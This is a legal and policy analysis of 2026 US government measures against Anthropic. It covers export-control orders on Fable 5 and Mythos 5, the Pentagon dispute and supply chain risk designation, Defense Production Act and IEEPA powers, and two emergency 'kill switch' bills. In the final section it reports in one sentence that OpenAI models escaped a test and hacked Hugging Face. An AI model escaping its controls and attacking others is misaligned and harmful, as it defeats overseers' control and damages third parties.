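Anthropic meanwhile worked closely with the government to train a new filter for Fable 5. It blocks the technique from Amazon's report in over 99% of cases, but it also blocks harmless requests more often during ordinary programming work. Blocked requests go to Opus 4.8, an older model. Lutnick lifted the controls on both models on June 30, and Anthropic restored Fable 5 to its own services the next day.

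Lutnick's letter of June 30 recorded three undertakings by Anthropic, which DW listed from a copy seen by Reuters:

- to detect and address security risks proactively
- to cooperate with the government on protocols for Mythos, Fable and future models
- to report malicious activity to the government

Under the arrangement, Anthropic said it would give the government expanded early access to models that significantly advance abilities relevant to national security, so that officials could test them and their safeguards before a broad release. It would also assign staff to work with the testers, provide computing power, and share its threat reports before publishing them. Some of this was already happening, since the company had worked with government testers for nearly two years. But the commitments extended to future models, while the order had covered only two existing ones.

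The full terms remain secret. Lutnick reserved the right to bring back the licence requirement if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its commitments. Spencer Fane notes that Lutnick set no criteria for doing so and offered no hearing or appeal.

Under the yielding condition, Anthropic had good reason to cooperate, because a stricter filter and earlier government testing probably harmed it much less than losing its best models for an unknown number of days. The government also made its next threat more credible. Kessler told Congress that other developers now knew BIS had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models" if they did not follow the voluntary process in Trump's June executive order.

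By September the relationship had improved. In an interview reported in Axios' *Lutnick* (2026), Lutnick said, "They've done what we asked. They're back on the right side."

Customers had no say in these negotiations, and many had contracts that did not anticipate such an order. Spencer Fane points out that 18 days is longer than the brief outages that suppliers usually give credits for, but may be too short to justify cancelling a contract. It advises companies to plan for a sudden government suspension and to consider requiring suppliers to show that they can switch to another model. If many customers follow this advice, they will also find it easier to leave Anthropic for ordinary commercial reasons.

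### The two legal grounds

Lutnick's June 12 letter relied on two provisions. One, Section 4817(b)(1) of the Export Control Reform Act, directs the Commerce Secretary to control exports of emerging and foundational technologies that are essential to national security. The text published by FindLaw permits interim controls such as telling someone that an export needs a licence, which is what an is-informed letter does. An export control expert cited by Reuters said the Commerce Department had never used this power before.

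However, the section covers only technology "identified pursuant to subsection (a)", which sets out the identification process, including a period for public comment. The Congressional Research Service's *The U.S. Export Control System and the Export Control Reform Act* likewise lists an interagency process for new controls on these technologies among the Act's requirements.

Two Democratic and two Republican House members raised this problem in a June 18 letter to Lutnick (*Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls*, Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026). They asked whether the Commerce Department had followed the interagency and public notice process before identifying the models as an emerging technology and, if not, what authority it had to skip that process. They also asked whether it had tested rival models against the same standard and what Anthropic would have to do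 to get the order lifted.

In his July testimony, Kessler confirmed that the order had not gone through an interagency review and said that none was necessary, because is-informed letters follow a different procedure from licences. This explains why other departments did not have to approve the letter, but not when or how the government had identified Fable 5 and Mythos 5 as emerging technologies. The department could argue that interim controls are meant for threats too urgent for the full process, but the wording of the Act appears to require identification even for interim controls.

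The other provision, section 744.22(b) of the export regulations, avoids this difficulty. It lets BIS tell a company that it needs a licence for specific exports when there is an unacceptable risk that they will be diverted to military intelligence in certain countries. A 2024 copy of the regulation from BIS lists Belarus, Burma, Cambodia, China, Russia and Venezuela, as well as two groups of countries under especially strict US controls.

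The order's breadth is hard to justify on this ground. Concern about Chinese or Russian military intelligence could justify restrictions on people linked to those services, and perhaps on everyone in those countries, but Lutnick's order also applied to people elsewhere, such as a dentist in Norway. Mayer Brown found no precedent for using such grounds to require a licence for every foreign person regardless of country or purpose.

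The government could reply that a list of countries would offer little protection, because a spy can open an account under a false identity anywhere. But the order had the same weakness, since it allowed Americans to keep their access and a spy could just as easily pose as one. A spy posing as an American lost access only because Anthropic could not tell which customers were American and so suspended everyone.

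### Whether using a model is an export

Both provisions depend on an export, a reexport or a transfer. When a customer in Toronto asked Fable 5 a question, the weights stayed on a server and only the answer reached Canada. Bloomberg Government's *Lutnick’s Anthropic Crackdown Claims New Power Over AI Models* (2026) describes the order as stretching technology transfer laws to cover mere use.

BIS had taken a narrower view for years. In advisory opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, it said that remote access to cloud software is not an export if the provider does not transfer technology or source code. The opinions were still on its website in June, according to Mayer Brown. On this view, a foreign user in Chicago does not receive a deemed export, because Anthropic gives that user an answer and keeps the model.

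Whole businesses have relied on this interpretation. Freshfields describes data centres in South-East Asia and the Middle East that rent out the computing power of advanced US chips to companies in places such as China. Exporting the chips themselves to those places would require a licence.

The department also had to treat the model as a controlled item. Export law defines technology as information necessary to develop, produce or use some other item, and Lutnick did not say which items Fable 5 and Mythos 5 were necessary for. The AI Diffusion Rule, which the Biden administration issued in January 2025, controlled the export of certain model weights, but Fable 5's customers never received the weights, and the Trump administration had announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule.

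The best defence of the order is probably that some of the model's answers could count as controlled exports. Freshfields notes that remote access can be an export when it gives someone controlled technology. A model that writes attack code might give a foreign user technical information that itself requires a licence. Mayer Brown suggests a similar reading, in which BIS was trying to control dangerous outputs without claiming authority over AI models in general. This reasoning would support a ban on some uses of Fable 5, but it is a weak justification for an order that also stopped foreigners from using the model for harmless tasks such as translation.

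Congress was already considering the Remote Access Security Act, which would give BIS clearer authority. Senators Dave McCormick and Ron Wyden introduced it in the Senate in December 2025. McCormick's office says in *Senators McCormick and Wyden Introduces Remote Access Security Act* (2025) that the 2018 Act "does not explicitly address remote access". The House passed its version 369 to 22 on January 12, 2026, according to Crowell & Moring's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act* (2026). At the end of July, the Senate had not yet voted on the bill.

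The U.S. House of Representatives' *Remote Access Security Act* defines remote access as a foreign person's use of a controlled item through a network from somewhere other than the item's physical location. BIS would decide which items and countries to cover. The bill would remove much of the doubt about cloud access, but BIS would still have to show that an AI model is an item under its jurisdiction.

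Mayer Brown argues that Congress would have no need to grant this power if BIS already had it. The argument is reasonable, but legislators also pass bills to remove doubts about existing powers, and the bill's sponsors were mainly concerned with Chinese companies renting chips. The three advisory opinions are stronger evidence against the order because they show how BIS understood the law. An agency can change its interpretation, but the Commerce Department did not answer Reuters' questions about its authority. One of Anthropic's customers challenged that authority in court while the order was in force.

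In November BIS restricted remote computing by controlling chip exports, without claiming that remote access is itself an export. As Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains, a company now needs a licence to export advanced chips if it knows they will go to a data centre that provides large amounts of computing power to companies headquartered in China or certain other countries.

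The November rule also followed a more open procedure than the June letter. BIS published the text, applied it to all exporters and invited comments for 60 days, although the rule took effect immediately. BIS (2026) said it had issued the rule at the direction of the Treasury and the National Security Council, which had also written it.

The same rule abolished the export category that the AI Diffusion Rule had created for model weights and did not replace it. Mayer Brown had suggested in June that BIS could use a temporary category with published technical thresholds, which would let all developers see which models worried the government. Without such a category, a developer may not learn that its model needs an export licence until it receives a letter.

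## Exclusion from government purchasing and the Pentagon dispute

The US government buys AI models as well as regulating them, so it can also hurt a developer through its purchasing. In February and March 2026 it told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, excluded the company from sensitive military systems, and told every military contractor to stop doing business with it. These measures cost a developer very different amounts, although people often describe them as a single ban. No statute allows the order to contractors.

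### Three ways to shut out a supplier

The mildest measure is declining to buy. Anthropic's *Brief of Petitioner* (2026), filed in the D.C. Circuit in April, lists the ordinary tools for this, none of which requires an agency to show that the supplier threatens national security. An agency can end a contract whenever that is in the government's interest, or because the supplier broke the terms. It can also arrange with a main contractor to remove a subcontractor, or refuse new work to a company whose integrity it doubts.

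The developer loses that agency's business, which in Anthropic's case was worth little. The Pentagon agreement had a ceiling of $200 million, but the Pentagon paid Anthropic only $2 million in 2025, according to contracting records cited in Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Casts Cloud of Doubt Over Anthropic’s AI Business* (2026). That is about one seven-thousandth of the company's $14 billion in annualized revenue as of February. The State Department had just signed a deal worth $19,000, and a general agreement let federal agencies use Claude for $1.

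A supply chain risk designation goes further. Under 10 U.S.C. § 3252 or 41 U.S.C. § 4713 (part of the 2018 supply chain act), the Pentagon can exclude a supplier from the systems each statute covers, even when the supplier's technology is part of another company's product. The developer loses subcontracts as well as direct sales, and the designation may deter customers with no ties to the military.

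The harshest measure is telling contractors to cut all ties with the developer. Lawyers call this a secondary boycott, because it threatens third parties for dealing with the target. On February 27 Hegseth wrote that no company doing business with the military could conduct "any commercial activity with Anthropic". Amazon, Microsoft and Nvidia all supply the military and had invested in Anthropic (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). Amazon and Microsoft also rent out Claude on their clouds, so Anthropic could have lost investors, computing power and a large share of its customers in the boycott. Charlie Bullock, a lawyer at the Institute for Law & AI, told Bloomberg that it would be "a death blow".

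| Measure | What the developer loses | Legal basis |
|---|---|---|
| Declining to buy | Its sales to that agency | Ordinary purchasing rules |
| Excluding a supplier from sensitive systems | Direct sales and subcontracts for the systems covered | § 3252 or § 4713, if officials make the required findings |
| Telling contractors to cut all ties | All business with any company that supplies the military | None |

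Trump's order extended the first measure to every federal agency. It also went beyond ordinary purchasing, because he made the ban permanent and gave agencies no choice. A lasting ban on a contractor normally requires debarment, a formal procedure in which the company receives notice and can answer the case against it.

### What the two statutes require

Congress wrote both statutes with sabotage in mind. Legislators debating the 2018 act discussed the Russian software company Kaspersky and the Chinese telecommunications companies Huawei and ZTE. Anthropic knew of only one earlier public use of the act, against a Swiss company with Russian ties. According to Mayer Brown's *Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation Takes Effect* (2026), Anthropic is the first American company to receive a supply chain risk designation.

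Section 3252 covers national security systems, such as those used for intelligence, military command and weapons. Before excluding a supplier, the defence secretary must consult procurement officials and find in writing that the exclusion is necessary and that no less intrusive measure is reasonably available. He must also explain to Congress which alternatives he considered. Pentagon rules require a risk assessment by the under secretary for intelligence. The statute does not give the supplier a hearing beforehand.

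Section 4713 covers more technology, including systems that handle sensitive but unclassified information and products with computing built into them. It also gives the supplier more protection, because the Pentagon must normally notify the company and give it 30 days to respond before making a designation. The secretary can postpone these steps if national security urgently requires it, and Hegseth relied on that exception. Anthropic replied that there was no emergency, because the Pentagon had accepted its restrictions for more than a year and planned to keep using Claude for up to six more months.

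A designation under Section 4713 can extend to other agencies. The Pentagon is a member of the Federal Acquisition Security Council, an interagency body whose process can lead to a supplier's removal across the government. According to Mayer Brown, the letter to Anthropic applied only to Pentagon purchases.

### From "all lawful uses" to an ultimatum

The dispute began in autumn 2025, when Anthropic and the Pentagon discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, a military AI platform. The Pentagon told Anthropic to remove all its usage restrictions and make Claude available to the military and its contractors "for all lawful uses". The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found that Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but refused to drop the two on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans.

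Anthropic gave practical reasons for both refusals. It believed that Claude was not yet reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, given the possible consequences of a mistake. It also thought that Claude, if used for surveillance, might collect more information about Americans than its user intended. And it thought that AI enabled kinds of surveillance that existing laws did not anticipate, so a promise to obey the law would offer limited protection.

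Amodei and Emil Michael, the Pentagon's under secretary for research and engineering, traded draft contract language by email from early December to early March. Amodei repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier if they could not agree. The two sides also argued in public. In January, Amodei published a long essay calling for firm limits on AI surveillance and autonomous weapons. Hegseth said that the Pentagon would not use models that "won't allow you to fight wars".

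Hegseth met Amodei on February 24. By Anthropic's account, which the government did not dispute, he praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called the company's concerns understandable, but said the Pentagon had many other suppliers who had never raised them. He then gave Anthropic until 5 pm on February 27 to accept "all lawful uses". If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk, or he might use the Defense Production Act to force it to supply Claude without the restrictions.

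The two threats were hard to reconcile, because together they implied that Claude was both too dangerous for the military to use and too important for it to do without. Amodei publicly refused on February 26, writing that Anthropic "cannot in good conscience" provide the access the Pentagon wanted.

### Two posts and a designation

At 3:47 pm on February 27, before the deadline, Trump announced on Truth Social that every federal agency must immediately stop using Anthropic's technology, though agencies such as the Pentagon would have six months to phase it out. He cited no law, and threatened "major civil and criminal consequences" if Anthropic did not help during that period. A little over an hour later, Hegseth, also without citing a law, ordered the designation and announced the contractor boycott on X.

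Michael finished the legal paperwork, a four-page risk memorandum, on Monday, March 2, one business day after the posts. Pentagon rules assign this assessment to the intelligence under secretary, but Michael wrote it while also negotiating with Anthropic. Hegseth signed the designation the next day. He did not discuss less intrusive measures in his notices to Congress.

Anthropic received two letters on March 4, one for each statute. That morning Michael emailed Amodei about the latest draft contract and wrote, "I think we are very close here." The next day the Pentagon's chief information officer told its leaders to remove Anthropic's products from all systems within 180 days and to write the restriction into current and future contracts. The Pentagon also cancelled the $200 million agreement. Anthropic sued on March 9.

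Michael's email is hard to reconcile with his memorandum from two days earlier, which described Anthropic as a hostile party and an unacceptable threat. An official who expected sabotage would have little reason to keep working on a contract. The designation makes more sense as a way to force a concession or, as the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California concluded, as punishment for criticising the government in public.

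### How quickly civilian agencies complied

Several civilian agencies acted within hours of Trump's Friday afternoon post. The General Services Administration, which buys products and services for other agencies, suspended Anthropic's models on its shared AI platform. The government's personnel office blocked access to Claude. A State Department official told colleagues to "cancel everything with Anthropic ASAP".

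The next day, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission refused a request to use Claude. On Monday, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent announced that his department was ending all use of Anthropic's products, and Claude was gone from its systems by the end of the week. The State Department switched its chatbot to an OpenAI model, according to the news site PPC Land. The Department of Veterans Affairs suspended access on Tuesday, and Homeland Security officials ordered firewall blocks.

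Agencies could act this quickly because they used Claude as a hosted service, which they could block without removing anything from their machines. They also needed no findings about risk, since they were following the president's instruction. Replacing the model took longer. On March 2, after Health and Human Services had announced that it was disabling Claude, its employees were told to work out what depended on the model and what might replace it.

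Agencies complied unevenly with the order. Anthropic conceded it had no evidence that four of the bodies it sued, including the Social Security Administration and the Federal Reserve Board, had carried it out. Some agencies only suspended their use of Anthropic's products. The General Services Administration restored the products on April 3, a day after the California court's injunction took effect, according to the law firm Wiley Rein's *ICYMI* (2026).

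### OpenAI's contract with the Pentagon

OpenAI was already negotiating to extend the military's use of ChatGPT from nonsensitive work to classified settings. Fortune (2026), citing Axios, reported that its chief executive, Sam Altman, told employees on February 26 that the company would push for the same limits on autonomous weapons and mass surveillance as Anthropic. Within hours of Hegseth's post, OpenAI announced a deal to replace Anthropic, according to BGR's *Anthropic Rejected The Pentagon's Surveillance Push*. Google and xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, also moved to take on classified work.

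Amodei attacked the deal in a memo to his staff, calling its safety arrangements "safety theater". He apologised after the memo leaked (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic CEO apologizes for leaked memo calling OpenAI staff ‘gullible’*).

OpenAI's contract makes the Pentagon's objection to Anthropic harder to understand. If OpenAI controls the filters on its military models, as it says, it has more technical ability to block a request than Anthropic had with Claude Gov. The explanation may be that OpenAI accepted the Pentagon's wording. Hegseth's January order required an "any lawful use" clause in every AI contract, so OpenAI presumably agreed to one and relied on the law and its own filters for protection. The Pentagon may have cared more about getting a supplier's written consent than about who operated the filters.

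The speed of the announcement is also weak evidence of how quickly OpenAI could do the work. Insiders told Axios that Claude was far better for warfare than its competitors, which might need months to come close (*Behind the Curtain*, Axios, 2026). These sources were anonymous and may have had an interest in a settlement, but the Pentagon's 180-day timetable also suggests it expected replacement to take months.

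### What contractors could still do with Claude

In his post, Hegseth told military contractors to cut all ties with Anthropic. His letters covered only certain Pentagon purchases, while the March 5 memorandum applied to all contracts with defence companies.

In court, the government's lawyers read the Section 3252 designation narrowly. They agreed that a contractor could keep using Claude for work unrelated to the Pentagon. It could even use Claude Code, under an ordinary licence, to write software for a national security system, according to the March injunction ruling of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California (2026). The designation barred Anthropic from being a contractor or subcontractor on such systems but did not cover every tool a contractor's programmers used.

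The Section 4713 designation was stricter. Hegseth told the D.C. Circuit that it barred contractors from using Anthropic's products "while working on Department contracts". The California court's injunction did not cover this designation, so a contractor that read only about the government's concessions in California could have wrongly concluded that its programmers were free to use Claude on military projects.

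Contractors might also have to report their use of Claude. Under the standard clause that applies the 2018 act, a contractor must check a federal database for exclusion orders at least every three months. If it finds that it has used a prohibited product on a government contract, it must report this within three business days. Mayer Brown advised companies to list any use of Claude on government work. But Wiley Rein noted in April that the government had not issued a formal exclusion order against Anthropic under the act, so it was unclear whether the reporting duty had begun.

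One of the government's lawyers told the California court that the boycott was no longer part of the case, according to Lawfare, and the government later conceded that no statute supported it. But the boycott remained hard to ignore, because Hegseth never withdrew his post and the government refused to agree to an injunction against the part about the boycott. The Pentagon can also enforce a boycott quietly by denying future contracts to companies that work with Anthropic. A cautious contractor might therefore drop Claude altogether, especially if separating its military work from the rest would cost more than changing suppliers.

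### The commercial damage

Krishna Rao, Anthropic's finance chief, said in sworn declarations that if the full restrictions stood, he expected revenue from defence contractors and other customers connected to the Pentagon to fall by 50% to 100%. He said Anthropic's total revenue for 2026 could fall by "multiple billions of dollars". The company's lawyer gave the judge a range from hundreds of millions to billions, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Anthropic Tells Judge Billions at Stake If US Shuns AI Tool*. The range was wide partly because the loss depended on how broadly each customer interpreted the ban.

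Insiders quoted by Axios predicted much larger losses, in the tens of billions of dollars in direct and indirect contracts over the coming years. They gave no calculation, so Rao's estimate is better evidence. That estimate still came from a company that needed to prove serious harm to win its case, although the government offered nothing to rebut it.

The losses Anthropic could document were smaller. One partner with a contract worth several million dollars a year replaced Claude with a rival's model in its work for the Food and Drug Administration, which has no connection to the military. According to PPC Land's report on the judge's findings, three deals fell through soon after the announcement and other potential partners delayed talks. More than 100 business customers asked Anthropic what the measures meant for them. Several trade associations told the court that their members had seen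 contracts terminated and partnerships frozen.

Anthropic's run-rate revenue nevertheless more than tripled between February and late May, and the Claude app topped Apple's download chart during the dispute. The government cited the revenue growth as evidence that the designation had not damaged Anthropic's reputation.

This growth does not show that the ban was harmless, because the ban was in full force only briefly. Less than five weeks passed between the February posts and April 2, when the California court's injunction took effect. Many large customers would have needed longer to replace a supplier. For this reason, the court gave little weight to Anthropic's finances after the injunction. However, the Section 4713 designation remained in force, so the later growth is some evidence that Anthropic could thrive under that measure alone.

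Fast growth can also hide a large loss. If the ban cost Anthropic $3 billion in 2026, the loss would equal about 9% of the more than $33 billion in sales the company reported for the first three quarters. Sales grew by at least 48% in both the second and third quarters, which is enough to hide such a loss completely. Measuring the damage would require knowing how much Anthropic would have sold without the ban, and the sales figures don't show that.

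App downloads are even less informative, because most consumers have no military contracts to lose.

The figures count against the most alarming predictions, since Anthropic survived and kept growing. But the measure Bullock called a death blow never took full effect. His prediction assumed contractors would have to obey Hegseth's post as written.

### Should a supplier have a veto?

The Pentagon mainly argued that a private company must not hold a veto over lawful military operations. In its view, elected leaders and the officers who answer to them decide how the country fights, and Congress and the courts set the limits. If a supplier adds its own restrictions, commanders may have to interpret the contract during a battle, and voters cannot remove the executives who wrote it.

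In early December, Michael asked Amodei what would happen if hypersonic missiles were heading for the United States and Anthropic's models could help stop them. *Pentagon’s Anthropic feud deepened after tense exchange over missile attacks* (Albergotti, 2026) reports that the answer outraged Michael. A missile attack may leave no time for a phone call, but Michael later told the court that at a December 4 meeting, Anthropic's leaders had said the Pentagon would have to call them for permission to make an exception to a restriction.

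Michael also complained that an Anthropic executive had questioned the use of Claude in a military operation. The executive had raised the matter with a software vendor, and Amodei later assured the Pentagon that Anthropic had no objection. There is no evidence that the company tried to stop the operation. The incident explains why officials worried about a supplier second-guessing them, even though Anthropic had no technical means of interfering.

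Anthropic denied wanting any part in operational decisions and said it had proposed contract language disclaiming such a role. It had sold the Pentagon a product with two restrictions that the Pentagon knew about and accepted. The Pentagon has also said it does not intend to use Claude for either restricted purpose, according to NTD's *Federal Appeals Court Allows Pentagon to Designate Anthropic as a Supply-Chain Risk*. If so, the restrictions would not have affected its current plans, but officials could still object to needing a company's permission if those plans changed.

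Anthropic's stronger reply was that a buyer who dislikes a supplier's terms can go elsewhere. Its lawyer told the appeals court that the government could simply not buy the model, as reported in Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026). Anthropic never claimed a right to the Pentagon's business. Judge Rita Lin (2026) stated in her order that the March injunction left the Pentagon free to stop using Claude and choose another supplier. Anthropic added that a real saboteur would have accepted the contract quietly instead of arguing about it in public.

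The government answered that cancelling Anthropic's own contract would not remove Claude from products that other companies sold to the Pentagon. This is a real problem, but Michael did not mention it in his memorandum, and purchasing rules already offer ways to exclude a subcontractor. The government also argued that it could no longer trust Anthropic, because the company might secretly alter a future model to reflect its own moral views. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, the D.C. Circuit upheld the Section 4713 designation in September, reasoning that weighing the risks of new technology was part of the secretary's job.

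Distrust is a good reason to stop buying from a supplier, and it may justify keeping the supplier's products out of weapons and intelligence systems. But it does not explain why the Treasury had to stop using Claude, or why a contractor should not use Claude to run payroll. Those measures make sense mainly as a warning to other companies.

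## Emergency powers to compel, seize or shut down

Export controls and purchasing bans restrict who can use a developer's model, but in February 2026 the Pentagon also threatened to make Anthropic supply Claude on terms the company had refused. US presidents have broad emergency powers to demand goods from private companies, but Congress wrote those powers for goods like steel and tanks, and lawyers disagree about how they apply to an AI model. No federal statute expressly lets an official shut down a dangerous model, although two bills from July would create that power.

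### Ordering a developer to stop or to supply

An order to stop offering an AI model is easy to obey and check. Anthropic withdrew Fable 5 and Mythos 5 within hours in June, and any customer could confirm that the models were no longer available.

An order to supply depends on the developer's continuing help. The government may need engineers to install the model, fix problems and train new versions as it becomes outdated. Employees who object can resign, or work slowly in ways that officials would struggle to detect. The order is easiest to enforce when the government already has the model, as the Pentagon did with Claude Gov, and only wants to escape a contract term.

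A developer ordered to stop loses sales, while one ordered to supply its product usually still gets paid but can no longer decide who uses it and for what. The developer forced to supply may also lose money if employees or other customers chose the company because of its restrictions.

Seizure goes further, because the government takes control of the property itself. To seize an AI model, the government might copy the weights or take over the servers that run them.

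### What the Defense Production Act can demand

Congress passed the Defense Production Act in 1950, at the start of the Korean War. Grabow's *The Defense Production Act* (2026) argues that presidents of both parties have since turned it into a general tool for intervening in the economy by defining national defence ever more broadly. The act was due to expire in September 2026, but EconoTimes' *Trump Invokes Defense Production Act to Support U.S. Petroleum Capacity* (2026) reports that Trump invoked it again on October 22 to expand petroleum capacity.

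The day after Hegseth's threat, Rozenshtein (2026) explained in *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can't Do to Anthropic* that the government's authority under the Act depends on which power it uses and what it demands.

A priority order requires a company to serve the government before its other customers. The Pentagon could, for example, require Anthropic to process the department's requests to Claude before those of commercial customers. Officials regularly use this power for military purchases, including software, and its legality is well established.

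The same section of the act lets the president require a capable company to accept a contract. It also lets him allocate materials, services and facilities "upon such conditions" as he thinks necessary. The government used the allocation power to ration aluminium and copper during the Korean War and to redirect medical supplies during the coronavirus pandemic. It has otherwise barely used it since the 1950s, so courts have said little about the power's limits.

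The act also lets the government demand information. President Joe Biden used this power in a 2023 executive order to make AI developers report on their training, safety tests and model weights. The order has since been rescinded, but the precedent makes it harder for a developer to argue that the act does not cover AI at all.

| Power | Deliver an existing model | Drop contract limits | Retrain a model |
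|---|---|---|---|
| Priority order | Yes, if the developer already sells it | Disputed | Probably not |
| Compelled contract or allocation | Probably | Disputed, but the wording favours the government | Doubtful |
| Information demand | No, only information about it | No | No |

The argument about contract limits depends on what counts as the product. The government could say that it is asking for an existing product on different terms, because Claude has the same weights and abilities with or without the usage policy. Anthropic could reply that its restrictions are part of the service and that it doesn't offer an unrestricted Claude to anyone.

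Each side can find support in the regulations. A company may reject a priority order if the buyer will not meet its "regularly established terms of sale or payment", but the Commerce Department can direct otherwise. Charlie Bullock, the lawyer who had warned about the contractor boycott, thought neither side's argument was "a slam dunk". Rozenshtein thought the breadth of the allocation power favoured the government.

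The facts about Claude Gov probably help the government too. Because the two disputed limits existed only in the contract and the Pentagon already had the model, an order removing those limits would have required almost no work from Anthropic. It would also have left Claude's training unchanged, so the model might still have refused some requests.

Forced retraining is harder to defend, because a retrained model looks much more like a new product. James Baker, a former chief judge of the US Court of Appeals for the Armed Forces, notes that some agencies believe they can make companies accept orders for things they do not normally produce, but he finds no clear support for this in the act. By default, the regulations also let a company refuse an order for an item it does not supply.

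The government's best textual argument is that the act defines "services" to include developing critical technology. Rozenshtein compares the problem to the FBI's attempts in 2015 and 2016 to make Apple write software that would unlock iPhones. A magistrate judge in New York refused one of those requests. The FBI had relied on the All Writs Act, which only fills gaps in court procedure, so the government would have a stronger case under a statute that expressly authorises compulsion. Anthropic could object to retraining on free speech grounds.

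### The threat against Anthropic

Officials told Anthropic on February 24 that they might invoke the act to use its software without the company's agreement, according to Bloomberg Law's *US Warns Anthropic to Allow Unrestricted Use of AI by Military* (2026). The next day, Democratic senators Elizabeth Warren and Andy Kim warned that using the act against American companies would destroy its bipartisan support, according to Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Threat From Hegseth Faces Democratic Criticism* (2026).

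Disobeying an order under the act can be a crime, so Rozenshtein expected Anthropic to comply under protest and immediately ask a court for a temporary restraining order, which can take only days. But as Baker put it, "sometimes the availability of potential authority is sufficient leverage", and Hegseth did not need to win in court if the company gave way first.

It was not enough here. Amodei refused on February 26, and by the next day the administration had apparently dropped the idea in favour of the supply chain risk designation, Lawfare reported. One likely reason is that the designation could punish Anthropic without requiring any work from it. A supply order would have left the Pentagon dependent on a company that had just publicly refused its terms.

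In August the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California treated the abandoned threat as evidence that officials did not really fear sabotage, since invoking the act would have meant that Anthropic was essential to national security. The judge also noted that the government was still discussing the use of Mythos in sensitive settings. After 18 months of vetting, the Pentagon had given Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance while the disputed restrictions were in force.

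The judge's inference is strong evidence against the sabotage claim, but weaker evidence against a claim that Anthropic was simply a difficult supplier. The designation rested on a fear that Anthropic would tamper with its own models, and forcing it to keep supplying them would increase that danger, especially if the government also wanted it to train new versions. But a government could consistently consider a product essential and its supplier unreliable, and might want compulsory powers for that reason.

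### Emergency economic powers

The International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA) of 1977 mainly lets the president block or prohibit transactions involving property in which a foreign country or foreign national has an interest. The president must first declare a national emergency over an unusual and extraordinary threat that comes largely from abroad. Many US economic sanctions rest on this law.

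A president could probably use IEEPA to forbid a developer from serving listed foreign companies. The statute is a poor basis for making a developer supply the Pentagon or stopping sales between Americans, because those transactions involve no obvious foreign property. The government might point to a developer's foreign shareholders, since the statute covers property in which a foreign national has "any interest". That argument would expose most large American companies to the same treatment.

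Congress also amended IEEPA in 1988 and 1994 to bar the president from using it to restrict the import or export of informational materials such as publications, films and news feeds, whatever their format. Federal courts relied partly on this exemption in 2020 when they blocked Trump's orders against TikTok, the Chinese-owned video app.

It is uncertain whether the exemption protects an AI model. A developer could argue that a chatbot's answers are text and therefore information. But the Treasury's sanctions rules generally limit the exemption to material that already exists at the time of the transaction, and a model generates its answers on request. Published weights look more like an existing work. However, the exemption excludes some export-controlled items, so the government might be able to remove the protection by placing export controls on the weights.

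On February 20, 2026, the Supreme Court ruled in *Learning Resources v. Trump* that the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA) does not authorise tariffs. Trump had based his tariffs on the president's power under the act to "regulate" imports. The ruling did not remove the act's express powers to block and prohibit foreign transactions, so an order cutting off named foreign customers would have about as strong a legal basis as before. A president would now find it harder to justify a licensing system for AI models using the word "regulate".

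The ruling may also affect the Defense Production Act. Rozenshtein reads the ruling as an application of the major questions doctrine, under which courts expect clear words from Congress before accepting that officials have a vast new power. Forced retraining would be more vulnerable to this objection than priority orders, which would not be vulnerable to it. But only three of the six justices in the majority relied on the doctrine, and the other three thought an ordinary reading of IEEPA was enough.

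### The 1952 steel seizure

The main precedent on seizure comes from the Korean War, when a pay dispute threatened to close most of the American steel industry. On April 8, 1952, hours before a planned strike, President Harry Truman ordered his commerce secretary, Charles Sawyer, to seize the mills. The companies' executives stayed on as managers for the government, and the mills kept making steel.

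Truman's government argued that the Constitution gave the president the power to act in an emergency. It did not rely on a statute. Congress had considered and rejected a similar power in 1947, and the government admitted that it had not met the conditions of the two laws that did allow seizures.

The companies sued, and a trial judge ruled for them on April 29, but higher courts let the government keep the mills during the appeal. On June 2, 55 days after the seizure, the Supreme Court struck it down by six votes to three in *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer*. In a separate opinion that became the most influential, Justice Robert Jackson wrote that a president's power is greatest when Congress has authorised an action, weakest when the action conflicts with Congress's will, and uncertain when Congress has been silent.

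A president who seized a developer's weights or servers without a statute would therefore probably lose, even during a war. The Defense Production Act would be little help, because Congress let the Act's original power to requisition property lapse in 1953.

The precedent offers much less protection against officials who can point to a statute. Lutnick cited export law in June, and Hegseth could have cited the Defense Production Act. A court then mostly has to decide what Congress meant, and the president may win.

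Fifty-five days is fast for a case that reaches the Supreme Court, but a long time for an AI developer to have nothing to sell. At Anthropic's May revenue run rate of about $129 million a day, a total halt of that length would cost the company about $7.1 billion in sales. The steel companies could wait more comfortably because they were still selling steel.

A court can also reverse the seizure of a steel mill more completely than the seizure of a model. If officials copied the weights, a judge could order them to delete every copy, but the developer would have trouble confirming that they had.

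### Two bills to let officials stop a model

Before the Anthropic disputes, Mark and Scher (2025) argued in *Governing AI R&D* that agencies could not require approval for AI models without a new law from Congress. They also warned that ordinary rule-making might be too slow for AI.

On July 23, 2026, House members introduced two bills that would each let officials stop a model in an emergency. Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, proposed the AI Kill Switch Act after OpenAI models escaped from a test and hacked another AI company, Hugging Face, according to Roll Call's *AI companies would need 'kill switch' under new bipartisan bill* (2026). Representative Jay Obernolte, a Republican, introduced the broader FRONTIER Act. The comparison below draws on the U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) and *FRONTIER Act* (2026).

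| | AI Kill Switch Act | FRONTIER Act |
|---|---|---|
| Who gives the order | Secretary of Homeland Security, after consulting the Commerce Secretary and the Director of National Intelligence | Commerce Secretary |
| What triggers it | An incident that has already happened, such as a loss of control, or unintended conduct that kills at least 10 people or does $100 million in damage | An imminent risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage |
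| How long it lasts | No stated limit | Up to 45 days provisionally, then 90 days at a time |
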